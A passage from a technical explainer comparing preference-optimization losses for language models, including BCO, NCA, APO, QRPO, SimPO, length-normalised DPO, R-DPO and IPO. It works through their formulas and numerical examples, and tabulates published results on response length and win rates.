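On paired data, the BCO loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so minimizing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. With $\delta=0$, this follows from expanding $(1+e^{-s_w})(1+e^{s_l})$. The product contains $1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}$, whose logarithm is the DPO loss, plus two positive terms, $e^{-s_w}$ and $e^{s_l}$. The shift $\delta$ makes these extra terms small, and its best value for one pair is the midpoint of the two scores. In practice, BCO uses a running estimate of the midpoint between the average scores of good and bad examples. The bound is loose early in training. In the two-answer example, the midpoint is 0.1 and the BCO loss is 1.109, compared with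 0.437 for DPO.

On paired data, adding the shift clearly improved results, bringing them level with DPO or, in two settings, slightly above it. This is consistent with the results for the log-sigmoid version of KTO, another shifted classifier that scored close to DPO.

BCO's second correction is for unpaired data in which the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels come from different kinds of prompts. If a model writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from coding prompts. The guarantee about the DPO loss assumes that both kinds of label cover the same prompts. Jung and colleagues therefore train a small classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone, and weight each thumbs-down example by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up. This raises the weight of thumbs-down examples on writing prompts and lowers it on coding prompts.

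Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) takes its name from a statistical method that trains a model to tell real data from noise. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) describes versions for numerical rewards and for preferences. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the loss for pairs as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_l)$$

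The preferred response appears in two terms of the NCA loss. The first term raises its score and the second lowers it, and they balance when $\sigma(s_w)=2/3$, which is a log-ratio of about 6.9 at $\beta=0.1$. NCA therefore has a finite target for the preferred response's score, but it always lowers the rejected response's score.

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) is a family of losses from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues that specify the direction in which each response should move. The version called APO-zero is

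$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(s_w)+\sigma(s_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with less force as either moves far from its starting probability. Apart from a constant, this is the KTO loss with the pair split into two separately labeled examples, a reference point of zero and weights of 1. A second version, APO-down, lowers the probability of both responses while still widening the gap between them. It is meant for a model whose own responses are better than the preferred ones in the training data. Choosing between the two versions requires knowing whether the preferred responses are better than the model's own, which can't be determined from the labels.

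The next table gives each loss's push on the two log-ratios, divided by $\beta$. A plus sign means that training raises the log-ratio. The last two columns show the push after 10 is added to both log-ratios, with KTO's reference point still at 1 and BCO's shift still at 0.1.

| | Preferred, at +4 | Rejected, at −2 | Preferred, at +14 | Rejected, at +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.354 | −0.354 | +0.354 | −0.354 |
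| KTO | +0.244 | −0.244 | +0.168 | −0.222 |
| BCO | +0.426 | −0.426 | +0.214 | −0.668 |
| NCA | +0.102 | −0.225 | −0.203 | −0.345 |
| APO-zero | +0.240 | −0.248 | +0.159 | −0.214 |

When the preferred and rejected responses both become more likely by the same log-probability, DPO's loss does not change, and it still pushes equally on both. BCO pushes hardest on the rejected response because it has become more likely, while NCA starts lowering the probability of the preferred response because it has passed its target.

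### Learning from numerical scores

A score contains more information than a preference pair or a good/bad label. Turning scores into pairs discards the size of the difference, so 9 against 8 and 9 against 2 become the same label. Turning them into good/bad labels keeps only which side of a threshold each response falls on.

In principle, one could fit the scores directly. The DPO derivation implies that each response's log-ratio should equal $r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, so a squared-error loss could train the policy on single responses if the normaliser $Z(x)$ were known. Matrenok and colleagues point out that $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. This average is hard to estimate by sampling because the exponential makes rare high rewards dominate it. They calculate that a usable estimate needs about $10^{40}$ samples when $\beta=0.1$ and rewards follow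 a standard normal distribution.

Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), changes the reward so that the normaliser has an exact formula. It works in three steps:

1. Sample some responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them.
2. Replace the score of each training response with its quantile $q$, the fraction of those reference responses that score no higher.
3. Train the policy so that each response's log-ratio matches the target for its quantile.

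If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scale. The normaliser is then a simple integral:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

At $\beta=0.1$, $\log Z$ is about 7.70, so the target log-ratio is $10q-7.70$. A response better than all the reference samples has a target of +2.30, and one at the median has a target of −2.70. Only responses above the 77th percentile have a positive target, meaning they should become more likely. Matrenok and colleagues note that the resulting policy resembles best-of-$N$ sampling with $N=1/\beta+1$, which here means generating 11 responses and keeping the best.

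Suppose the preferred answer in the two-answer example has a quantile of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.3. Their target log-ratios are +1.30 and −4.70, and their current log-ratios are +4 and −2. Both pairs differ by 6, so a squared-error loss on differences would be zero, and REBEL, an earlier method that fits differences in reward, would make no change. QRPO would lower both log-ratios by 2.70 to match their targets.

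Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method on chat data. They started from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and used the same reward model to produce both the scores and the pairs. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

| | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback data | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
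| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback data | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO has a clear lead with Llama, but little or none with Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, scored by the share of tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%, from a starting point of 20.9%.

Numerical detail may account for little of this advantage. On the Magpie-Air data, QRPO used one reference sample per prompt, so the quantile could only be 1 or 0, depending on whether the response scored at least as well as that sample. On UltraFeedback, it used three samples, which allowed four possible values. REBEL used the exact differences in score and did worse than DPO in most of these tests. Fixed targets for each response may matter more than fine gradations in the reward. Additional reference samples did steadily improve QRPO when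 the training responses came from the reference model itself, so the extra precision has some value in that case.

The quantile also discards some information about absolute quality. If every response from the reference model is poor, the least bad of them still has a quantile of 1. QRPO measures quality only relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompt, though this is a more useful baseline than one arbitrary rejected answer.

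### What each format costs

| Feedback | What developers must collect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Two responses to one prompt and a comparison | Absolute quality, the size of the difference, and comparisons between prompts |
| Good or bad | One response and one judgement | Degrees of quality, including which of two good responses is better |
| Score | One response and a rating, test result or reward-model score; for QRPO, also scored reference samples | Little in principle, if the scale means the same thing for every rater and prompt |

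Jung and colleagues describe paired data as labour-intensive, because someone must read two responses to every prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that binary feedback is more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect, though they don't give cost figures for either type. The strongest argument for binary feedback is that a deployed product can gather it from ordinary use, where people rarely see two answers side by side. Matrenok and colleagues also consider rating scales easier than comparisons for human feedback. This advantage is less certain, since two raters can agree on which answer is better and still give different scores. Scores are most attractive when a program produces them, as with software tests.

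Developers can convert scores into pairs or binary labels, but going the other way requires assumptions. Splitting pairs for KTO assumes that every preferred response is good and every rejected one is bad, which fails when both answers are good or both are bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive and expect a more careful conversion to work better. The assumption also limits their evidence, because their binary labels came from preference datasets. Jung and colleagues created binary labels by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Clicks from real users are likely to be messier, because people choose when to click and may react to something other than the quality of the answer.

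## Whether a response's score should depend on its length

DPO scores a response by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens. In the two-answer example, the sum has 40 terms for the preferred answer and 10 for the rejected one. SimPO and length-normalised DPO divide each sum by the number of tokens. R-DPO keeps the sum but adds a penalty for each token. Researchers proposed these changes partly because models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers, though it isn't clear that the sum causes this.

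### How sums grow with length

A response's summed log-probability falls as the response gets longer. At an average of −1.4 per token, 10 tokens add up to −14, 40 tokens to −56 and 400 tokens to −560. If a loss compared these sums directly, the result would depend mostly on the responses' lengths.

The log-ratio removes much of this effect, because the log-probability under the reference model also falls with length. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, whatever the length. As training changes the policy, the changes add up over more tokens in long responses. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.1, a 10-token response gains 1 and a 400-token response gains 40. Changes in random directions also accumulate, but more slowly. If they are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 per token, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.95 for 10 tokens and 6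 for 400. A long response can therefore have a large positive or a large negative score. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, argue that the reference model in DPO implicitly corrects for length, but that the variance of the log-ratio still increases with length.

The gradient is also a sum over tokens. In the example, DPO pushes up the log-probability of each of the preferred answer's 40 tokens with a strength of 0.035 ($\beta$ times the weight of 0.354) and pushes down that of each of the rejected answer's 10 tokens with the same strength, so the total push on the longer response is four times as large.

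### Biased labels, sensitive losses and longer outputs

"Length bias" can refer to the labels, the loss or the trained model's answers. These are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Labels are biased if raters favour longer answers more than their quality justifies. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that preferred responses were on average about 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic-HH and about 8% longer in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Model judges can have the same bias. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences with one trained on pairs labelled by a rule based on the size of the model that wrote each response. The first wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favoured length.

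A loss can be sensitive to length even when the labels are not biased. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO is length-sensitive and proposes a modified loss that made outputs 10–40% shorter while improving performance.

Developers noticed longer outputs before the other problems. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the Tulu 2 models, found that the DPO-trained versions generally gave longer answers than the others. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a longer answer can be better.

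Park and colleagues' experiments suggest that label bias alone doesn't explain the longer outputs. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on both datasets. Although the preferred responses were only 5–8% longer than the rejected ones, the DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. They then treated $\beta$ times the log-ratio as a reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the trained policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO's implicit reward generalises badly outside its training data, much as an explicit reward model does in RLHF.

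Part of this correlation would probably appear even if training had taught the policy nothing about length. The average log-ratio over a policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is never negative and builds up token by token, so longer samples would tend to have higher log-ratios. The doubling of answer length is the stronger evidence.

### SimPO's average log-probability

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, wanted a score that needs no reference model. The summed log-probability meets that requirement but works badly when the responses differ in length. In the example, the sums are −56 and −14, a gap of −42. With $\beta=0.1$, the sigmoid's input is −4.2 and the gradient weight is 0.985, so training would push almost as hard as it can to overcome a difference that comes mostly from length. Meng and colleagues warn that inflating the probabilities of long sequences this way can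 lead the model to produce degenerate text.

They use the average log-probability per token instead, multiplied by $\beta$:

$$s_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\beta\cdot\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry model, with a margin $\gamma$ by which the preferred response should lead, gives the full loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

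In the example, the preferred answer averages −56/40 = −1.4 per token and the rejected one −14/10 = −1.4. SimPO's scores are therefore tied, whereas DPO has a gap of 6. With no margin, the SimPO loss is 0.693 and the weight is one half, as if the policy had learned nothing about this pair. Under the reference model the averages were −1.5 and −1.2, so the policy has closed a gap of 0.3 that favoured the rejected answer. DPO's loss reflects that improvement, while SimPO's depends only on the current policy.

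Meng and colleagues also argue that the average log-probability is close to the quantity that guides text generation. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by log-ratio, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. The average is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial answers and extends the best ones. But for the two main benchmarks, they generated answers with their own models by random sampling or by taking the most likely token at each step. Neither method divides by length, so the match between training and generation is looser than they suggest.

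The ablation that removes the division by length and keeps the rest of SimPO is better evidence. It used two versions of Mistral-7B. For Mistral-Base, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model themselves and then used UltraFeedback's preference pairs. For Mistral-Instruct, they took an existing chat model and built new pairs from its own answers. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 demanding technical questions whose answers GPT-4 Turbo judges. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates include a correction for length, and each benchmark measures length in its own units.

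| | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Answer length | Arena-Hard win rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 21.5 | 1868 | 16.6 | 699 |
| Mistral-Base, without normalisation | 11.9 | 2345 | 9.4 | 851 |
| Mistral-Instruct, SimPO | 32.1 | 2193 | 21.0 | 539 |
| Mistral-Instruct, without normalisation | 19.1 | 2067 | 16.3 | 679 |

Without normalisation, the models produced long, repetitive text, and their win rates fell sharply. Extra length can't fully explain the drop, because on AlpacaEval 2 the Mistral-Instruct model without normalisation wrote slightly shorter answers and still lost 13 points. The ablation shows that a loss without a reference model needs some correction for length. It is much weaker evidence about DPO, whose reference model already corrects for length.

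### Length-normalised DPO

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratio over tokens. Ahrabian and colleagues call it LN-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}h_\theta(x,y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}h_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

In the example, the preferred answer's log-ratio of +4 becomes 4/40 = 0.1 per token, and the rejected answer's −2 becomes −2/10 = −0.2. The gap is 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3. With $\beta=5$, the sigmoid's input is 1.5, the predicted preference is 0.818 and the loss is 0.201.

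The much larger $\beta$ compensates for the division. Each log-ratio now has the coefficient $\beta/|y|$, so $\beta=5$ is equivalent to DPO's usual 0.1 on a 50-token response and to 0.01 on a 500-token response. A single value of $\beta$ therefore can't reproduce ordinary DPO on a dataset with responses of many lengths.

LN-DPO is also SimPO with a different margin for each pair. The margin is $\beta$ times the gap between the two average log-probabilities under the reference model, though Ahrabian and colleagues' formula leaves out the $\beta$. In the example, the margin is 5 × (−1.5 + 1.2) = −1.5. Subtracting this from SimPO's gap of zero gives 1.5, the same input as before.

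Ahrabian and colleagues compared the three losses on Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model. They trained it on one safety and helpfulness dataset, tested it on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The next table shows results at each method's best settings, with LN-DPO and SimPO given as changes relative to DPO.

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward-model score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
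| Average length in tokens | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

LN-DPO shortened the answers by about a sixth with almost no change in quality. KL divergence was also lower, but the researchers summed it over tokens, so shorter answers reduce it automatically. Dividing average divergence by average length gives roughly 0.46 per token for DPO, 0.40 for LN-DPO and 0.47 for SimPO. LN-DPO seems to have reduced drift per token a little, and SimPO not at all. The effect on length was weaker when the researchers included less successful settings.

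Length normalisation doesn't always improve DPO. When Meng and colleagues added it, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for Mistral-Base but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral-Instruct. They point out that preferred responses in the Mistral-Base data were often longer than the rejected ones, while the two were about equal in length in the Mistral-Instruct data. This fits the idea that normalisation mostly helps when preferred responses tend to be longer, though two settings are not enough to establish it.

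*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), whose loss weights each token's log-ratio by attention scores, also reports that adding length normalisation significantly lowered results on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions. The paper notes that normalisation effectively reduces $\beta$. This makes such comparisons hard to interpret, because a change meant to correct for length also changes how strongly the loss reacts to drift.

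### R-DPO: a price for every token

Park and colleagues kept DPO's sum and put the correction in the reward. Their method, known as R-DPO, subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The rest follows the DPO derivation, with $r-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. The optimal policy is

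$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the original reward moves the penalty to the other side of the equation, where its sign is positive:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h^*(x,y)+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Park and colleagues assume that raters still choose according to $r$, without the penalty. This is therefore the expression that goes into the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss is

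$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\cdot\text{gap}+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

The plus sign in front of $\alpha|y_w|$ discourages long answers by reducing the gradient weight when the preferred answer is longer. In the example, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the preferred answer's 30 extra tokens add 0.3 to the sigmoid's input, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9. Length now accounts for part of the preference in the loss, so the gradient weight falls from 0.354 to 0.289.

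Suppose raters chose the preferred answer 64.6% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.6. DPO would settle at a gap of 6, and R-DPO with $\alpha=0.01$ would settle at a gap of 3. With $\alpha=0.02$, R-DPO would settle at zero, so the policy would favour the longer answer no more than the reference model did. If the length term had a minus sign and $\alpha=0.01$, training would settle at a gap of 9 and encourage longer answers. A formula with a minus sign is correct only if it also reverses the order of the two lengths.

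Under the optimal policy, the penalty multiplies a response's probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$ for each extra token. This factor is about 0.905 at these settings, so ten extra tokens reduce the probability to 37% of what it was. Changing $\beta$ without changing $\alpha$ therefore also changes how strongly length is penalized.

The next table compares the push on each token in the example. A plus sign means that training raises the token's log-probability.

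| | Sigmoid input | Each of the preferred answer's 40 tokens | Each of the rejected answer's 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.6 | +0.035 | −0.035 |
| R-DPO, $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.01$ | 0.9 | +0.029 | −0.029 |
| LN-DPO, $\beta=5$ | 1.5 | +0.023 | −0.091 |
| SimPO, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=0$ | 0 | +0.025 | −0.100 |

R-DPO changes the weight of each pair but still weights all tokens within it equally. LN-DPO and SimPO give both responses in a pair the same total weight, so if one response is four times as long as the other, each token in the shorter one gets four times the weight. Neither method penalises length itself.

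In Park and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO brought answer lengths much closer to those of the SFT model without significantly changing the win rate at a given $\beta$, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers. R-DPO with a small $\beta$ produced answers about as long as DPO with $\beta=0.5$, but its win rates were close to 20% higher on Anthropic-HH and 15% higher on Reddit summaries.

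In one comparison on Anthropic-HH, R-DPO also kept improving for longer than DPO. DPO's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and its win rate peaked there. R-DPO finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO learns the simple pattern of length first and then fails to pick up subtler ones. They tested only one model size on two fairly small datasets.

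Meng and colleagues' results allow a comparison across four models. These are the average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2:

| | SFT model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1477 | 1335 | 1868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1676 | 1808 | 1784 | 2193 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1082 | 1585 | 1529 | 1795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1920 | 1883 | 1854 | 1825 |

R-DPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's in every setting. SimPO's were the longest in three of the four settings, and for Mistral-Base they were twice as long as the SFT model's. Meng and colleagues nevertheless describe SimPO as exploiting length very little, because the length correction raises its win rate. It does so in three settings, but for Mistral-Instruct it lowers the win rate from 34.8 to 32.1. Averaging makes a loss less sensitive to length, but the trained model may still write more.

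### Length normalisation in current recipes

Several published recipes use length-normalised DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares it with standard DPO and SimPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, so the developers tuned it further and used it for the final models. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the same loss the "OLMo setting", after the institute's OLMo models, and applies it to OLMo 2 with $\beta=5$. *Limite 1B* (2026) also uses $\beta=5$, and argues that when log-ratios are summed, the gap between responses of different lengths partly reflects length instead of quality.

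Liquid AI trained its LFM2 models with a family of length-normalised losses, again with $\beta=5$. One version subtracts a margin of 0.1 from the length-normalised DPO gap and adds an APO-zero term to the loss with a weight of 0.2. In the two-answer example, the DPO part has a sigmoid input of 1.4 and a loss of 0.220. The APO-zero term uses the two scores separately, 0.5 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, and lowers the total loss to 0.150.

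Developers can also control length through the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a length bias in its unfiltered preference pairs. In at least a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model, the two responses differed by 538 tokens or more. Over that many tokens, a rise of 0.01 in each token's log-ratio adds 5.4 to DPO's gap, nearly as much as the whole gap in the example. Length control during DPO made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its benchmark scores at that stage. After the reinforcement learning that followed, however, the length-controlled model was better, and its training had been more reliable.

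These reports show that length normalisation is an established choice, at least among developers who publish their methods. They are weaker evidence that it improves results, because the developers selected it alongside other settings and usually tested it on their own data mixture.

### What averaging gives up

The main theoretical objection is that an average log-probability isn't the log-probability of a response. DPO's derivation depends on this, because the policy is a probability distribution over whole responses. In LN-DPO, the reward corresponds to $\frac{\beta}{|y|}h^*(x,y)+c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Solving for the log-ratio gives

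$$h^*(x,y)=\frac{|y|}{\beta}\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)$$

Suppose a 40-token answer and a 10-token answer are equally good, each with a reward 0.5 above $c(x)$. With $\beta=5$, their log-ratios are 4 and 1, so the first becomes 55 times as likely as under the reference model and the second 2.7 times as likely. The RLHF objective would multiply both probabilities by the same factor. Similarly, if both rewards were equally far below $c(x)$, the longer answer's probability would fall by a larger factor. Dividing by length therefore removes one dependence on length but introduces another, and the resulting policy does not solve the RLHF objective for any fixed $\beta$.

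SimPO moves further from sequence probabilities. It scores the two answers in the example as a tie, although the policy is about $10^{18}$ times as likely to produce the exact text of the rejected one. That gap is less serious than it looks, because there are vastly more possible 40-token answers than 10-token ones, and users care about the kind of answer they get rather than its exact wording. The average log-probability per token is a reasonable measure of how natural each step of an answer is for the model, but it can't support the guarantees that DPO derives from whole-sequence probabilities.

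Length-normalised probabilities also need not sum to 1 across all possible responses. Imagine a model that writes two tokens and chooses each from two equally likely options. Its four possible responses each have a probability of 0.25, which sum to 1. The length-normalised probability $\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ of each response is 0.5, and these sum to 2.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, try to restore some of this missing constraint. A pairwise loss can be satisfied while both responses become less likely, which shifts probability to responses outside the dataset. Their penalty discourages changes in the pair's combined length-normalised probability:

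$$\mathcal{R}=\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Im and colleagues add the penalty to length-normalised DPO to make N-DPO, and to SimPO to make N-SimPO. In the example, the combined value is 0.493 under the policy and 0.524 under the reference model, so the penalty is only 0.0037 times $\lambda$. With ordinary probabilities it would be about 4 times $\lambda$ and depend almost entirely on the short answer, because the long answer's probability is negligible by comparison. That is why they normalise for length. But normalising also means that the penalty doesn't preserve actual probability. The true combined probability of the two answers has fallen by 86% in the example, and the penalty barely changes.

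The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change from the starting model's scores on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, win rate | 23.66 | 25.48 | 26.34 | 26.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, benchmarks | −2.80 | −0.98 | −3.27 | −3.41 |
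| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, win rate | 21.72 | 24.97 | 26.74 | 25.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, benchmarks | −3.25 | +3.04 | +1.14 | +3.69 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT, win rate | 8.96 | 9.88 | 5.15 | 8.70 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT, benchmarks | −1.58 | +0.72 | −0.73 | −4.81 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models. (Im and colleagues describe Llama's gain in win rate as over 20%, but these figures imply 15%.) N-DPO adds both length normalisation and the penalty, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers also tested normalisation alone and found that adding the penalty improved AlpacaEval results. SimPO already normalises for length, so the penalty is the only change there. The results were mixed, with a higher win rate for one of the three models and better benchmark scores for a different one.

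## How far apart the two responses should be pushed

Dividing by length changes the units of the gap between two responses, but it doesn't settle how large the gap should be. DPO sets no limit, because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Other losses include a constant that researchers usually call a margin, though the word covers several different things:

- IPO has a target. The loss is lowest at one particular gap, and training narrows any gap that exceeds it.
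- Hinge losses, such as the one in SLiC-HF, have a floor. Training widens the gap until it reaches the floor and then leaves the pair alone.
- SimPO has an offset inside a logistic loss. The offset strengthens the push at every gap, but the push never ends.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the gap when the coefficient ($\beta$, or $\tau$ for IPO) is 0.1. Each figure is the downward slope of the loss divided by that coefficient. A negative figure means that training narrows the gap.

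| Gap | DPO, no margin | IPO, target of 5 | Hinge, floor of 10 | Logistic with an offset of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.881 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 6 (the example) | 0.354 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.119 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 60 | 0.002 | −11.0 | 0 | 0.007 |

### Why near-certain labels defeat DPO's penalty

The main theoretical argument for a finite target comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They replace the reward in the RLHF objective with a function of the preference probabilities themselves:

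$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the share of raters who would prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that the responses in the dataset came from. The coefficient $\tau$ has the role that $\beta$ has in RLHF. $\Psi$ can be any function that never decreases, and the objective is known as ΨPO. The first step of the DPO derivation gives its optimum:

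$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{g(x,y)/\tau},\qquad g(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Let $\Psi$ be the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves the reward of $y$ minus a constant, so the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Both methods therefore maximise average log-odds.

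Log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Going from 50% to 90% adds 2.2, and going from 90% to 98.8% adds another 2.2. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. No finite penalty on drift can offset an infinite reward, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of $\tau$.

Raters seldom all agree, but a small sample can easily make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer answer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time. With one label per pair, as in many preference datasets, the observed share preferring A is always 0% or 100%.

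RLHF is less prone to this problem. Its reward model would need infinite rewards to fit such labels perfectly, but in practice developers regularise it, and it underfits. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting helps keep the final policy close to the reference model, and that DPO loses this benefit because it has no separate reward model. They acknowledge that stopping training early can limit the problem in DPO.

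The argument is about where training would end up if it ran forever. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows, so a normal training run may stop well before the policy becomes extreme. How much the argument matters in practice depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and how much an update on one pair affects the others.

### Deriving IPO

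Azar and colleagues remove the infinity by choosing a bounded $\Psi$. The simplest choice is the identity, $\Psi(q)=q$, which gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Then $g$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random response from $\mu$, written $p^*(y\succ\mu)$. The policy maximises its win rate against the responses in the dataset minus the drift penalty. This objective doesn't assume a Bradley–Terry model or any hidden reward.

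To get a loss, take the logarithm of the optimal policy for two responses and subtract one from the other. The normaliser cancels, as it did for DPO:

$$\text{gap}^*(y,y')=\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu)-p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}$$

Win rates differ by at most 1, so the optimal gap can never exceed $1/\tau$. A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair is optimal, which suggests minimising the squared error:

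$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(\text{gap}(y,y')-\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu)-p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The dataset contains only labels, not these win rates. Let $I$ be 1 if the rater preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing the difference in win rates with $I$ changes the loss only by a constant, even though the average of $I$ for a given pair is generally not the difference in win rates. This holds because the gap is a difference between two log-ratios, $h(y)-h(y')$, and both responses come from the same distribution. In the expanded square, only the average of the gap times $I$ combines the policy with the labels. This average equals $\mathbb{E}[(2p^*(y\succ\mu)-1)\,h(y)]$, and so does the average of the gap times the difference in win rates.

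Every recorded pair then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the label is 1, and with the rejected response first, it is 0. Writing "gap" for the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the average of the two terms is

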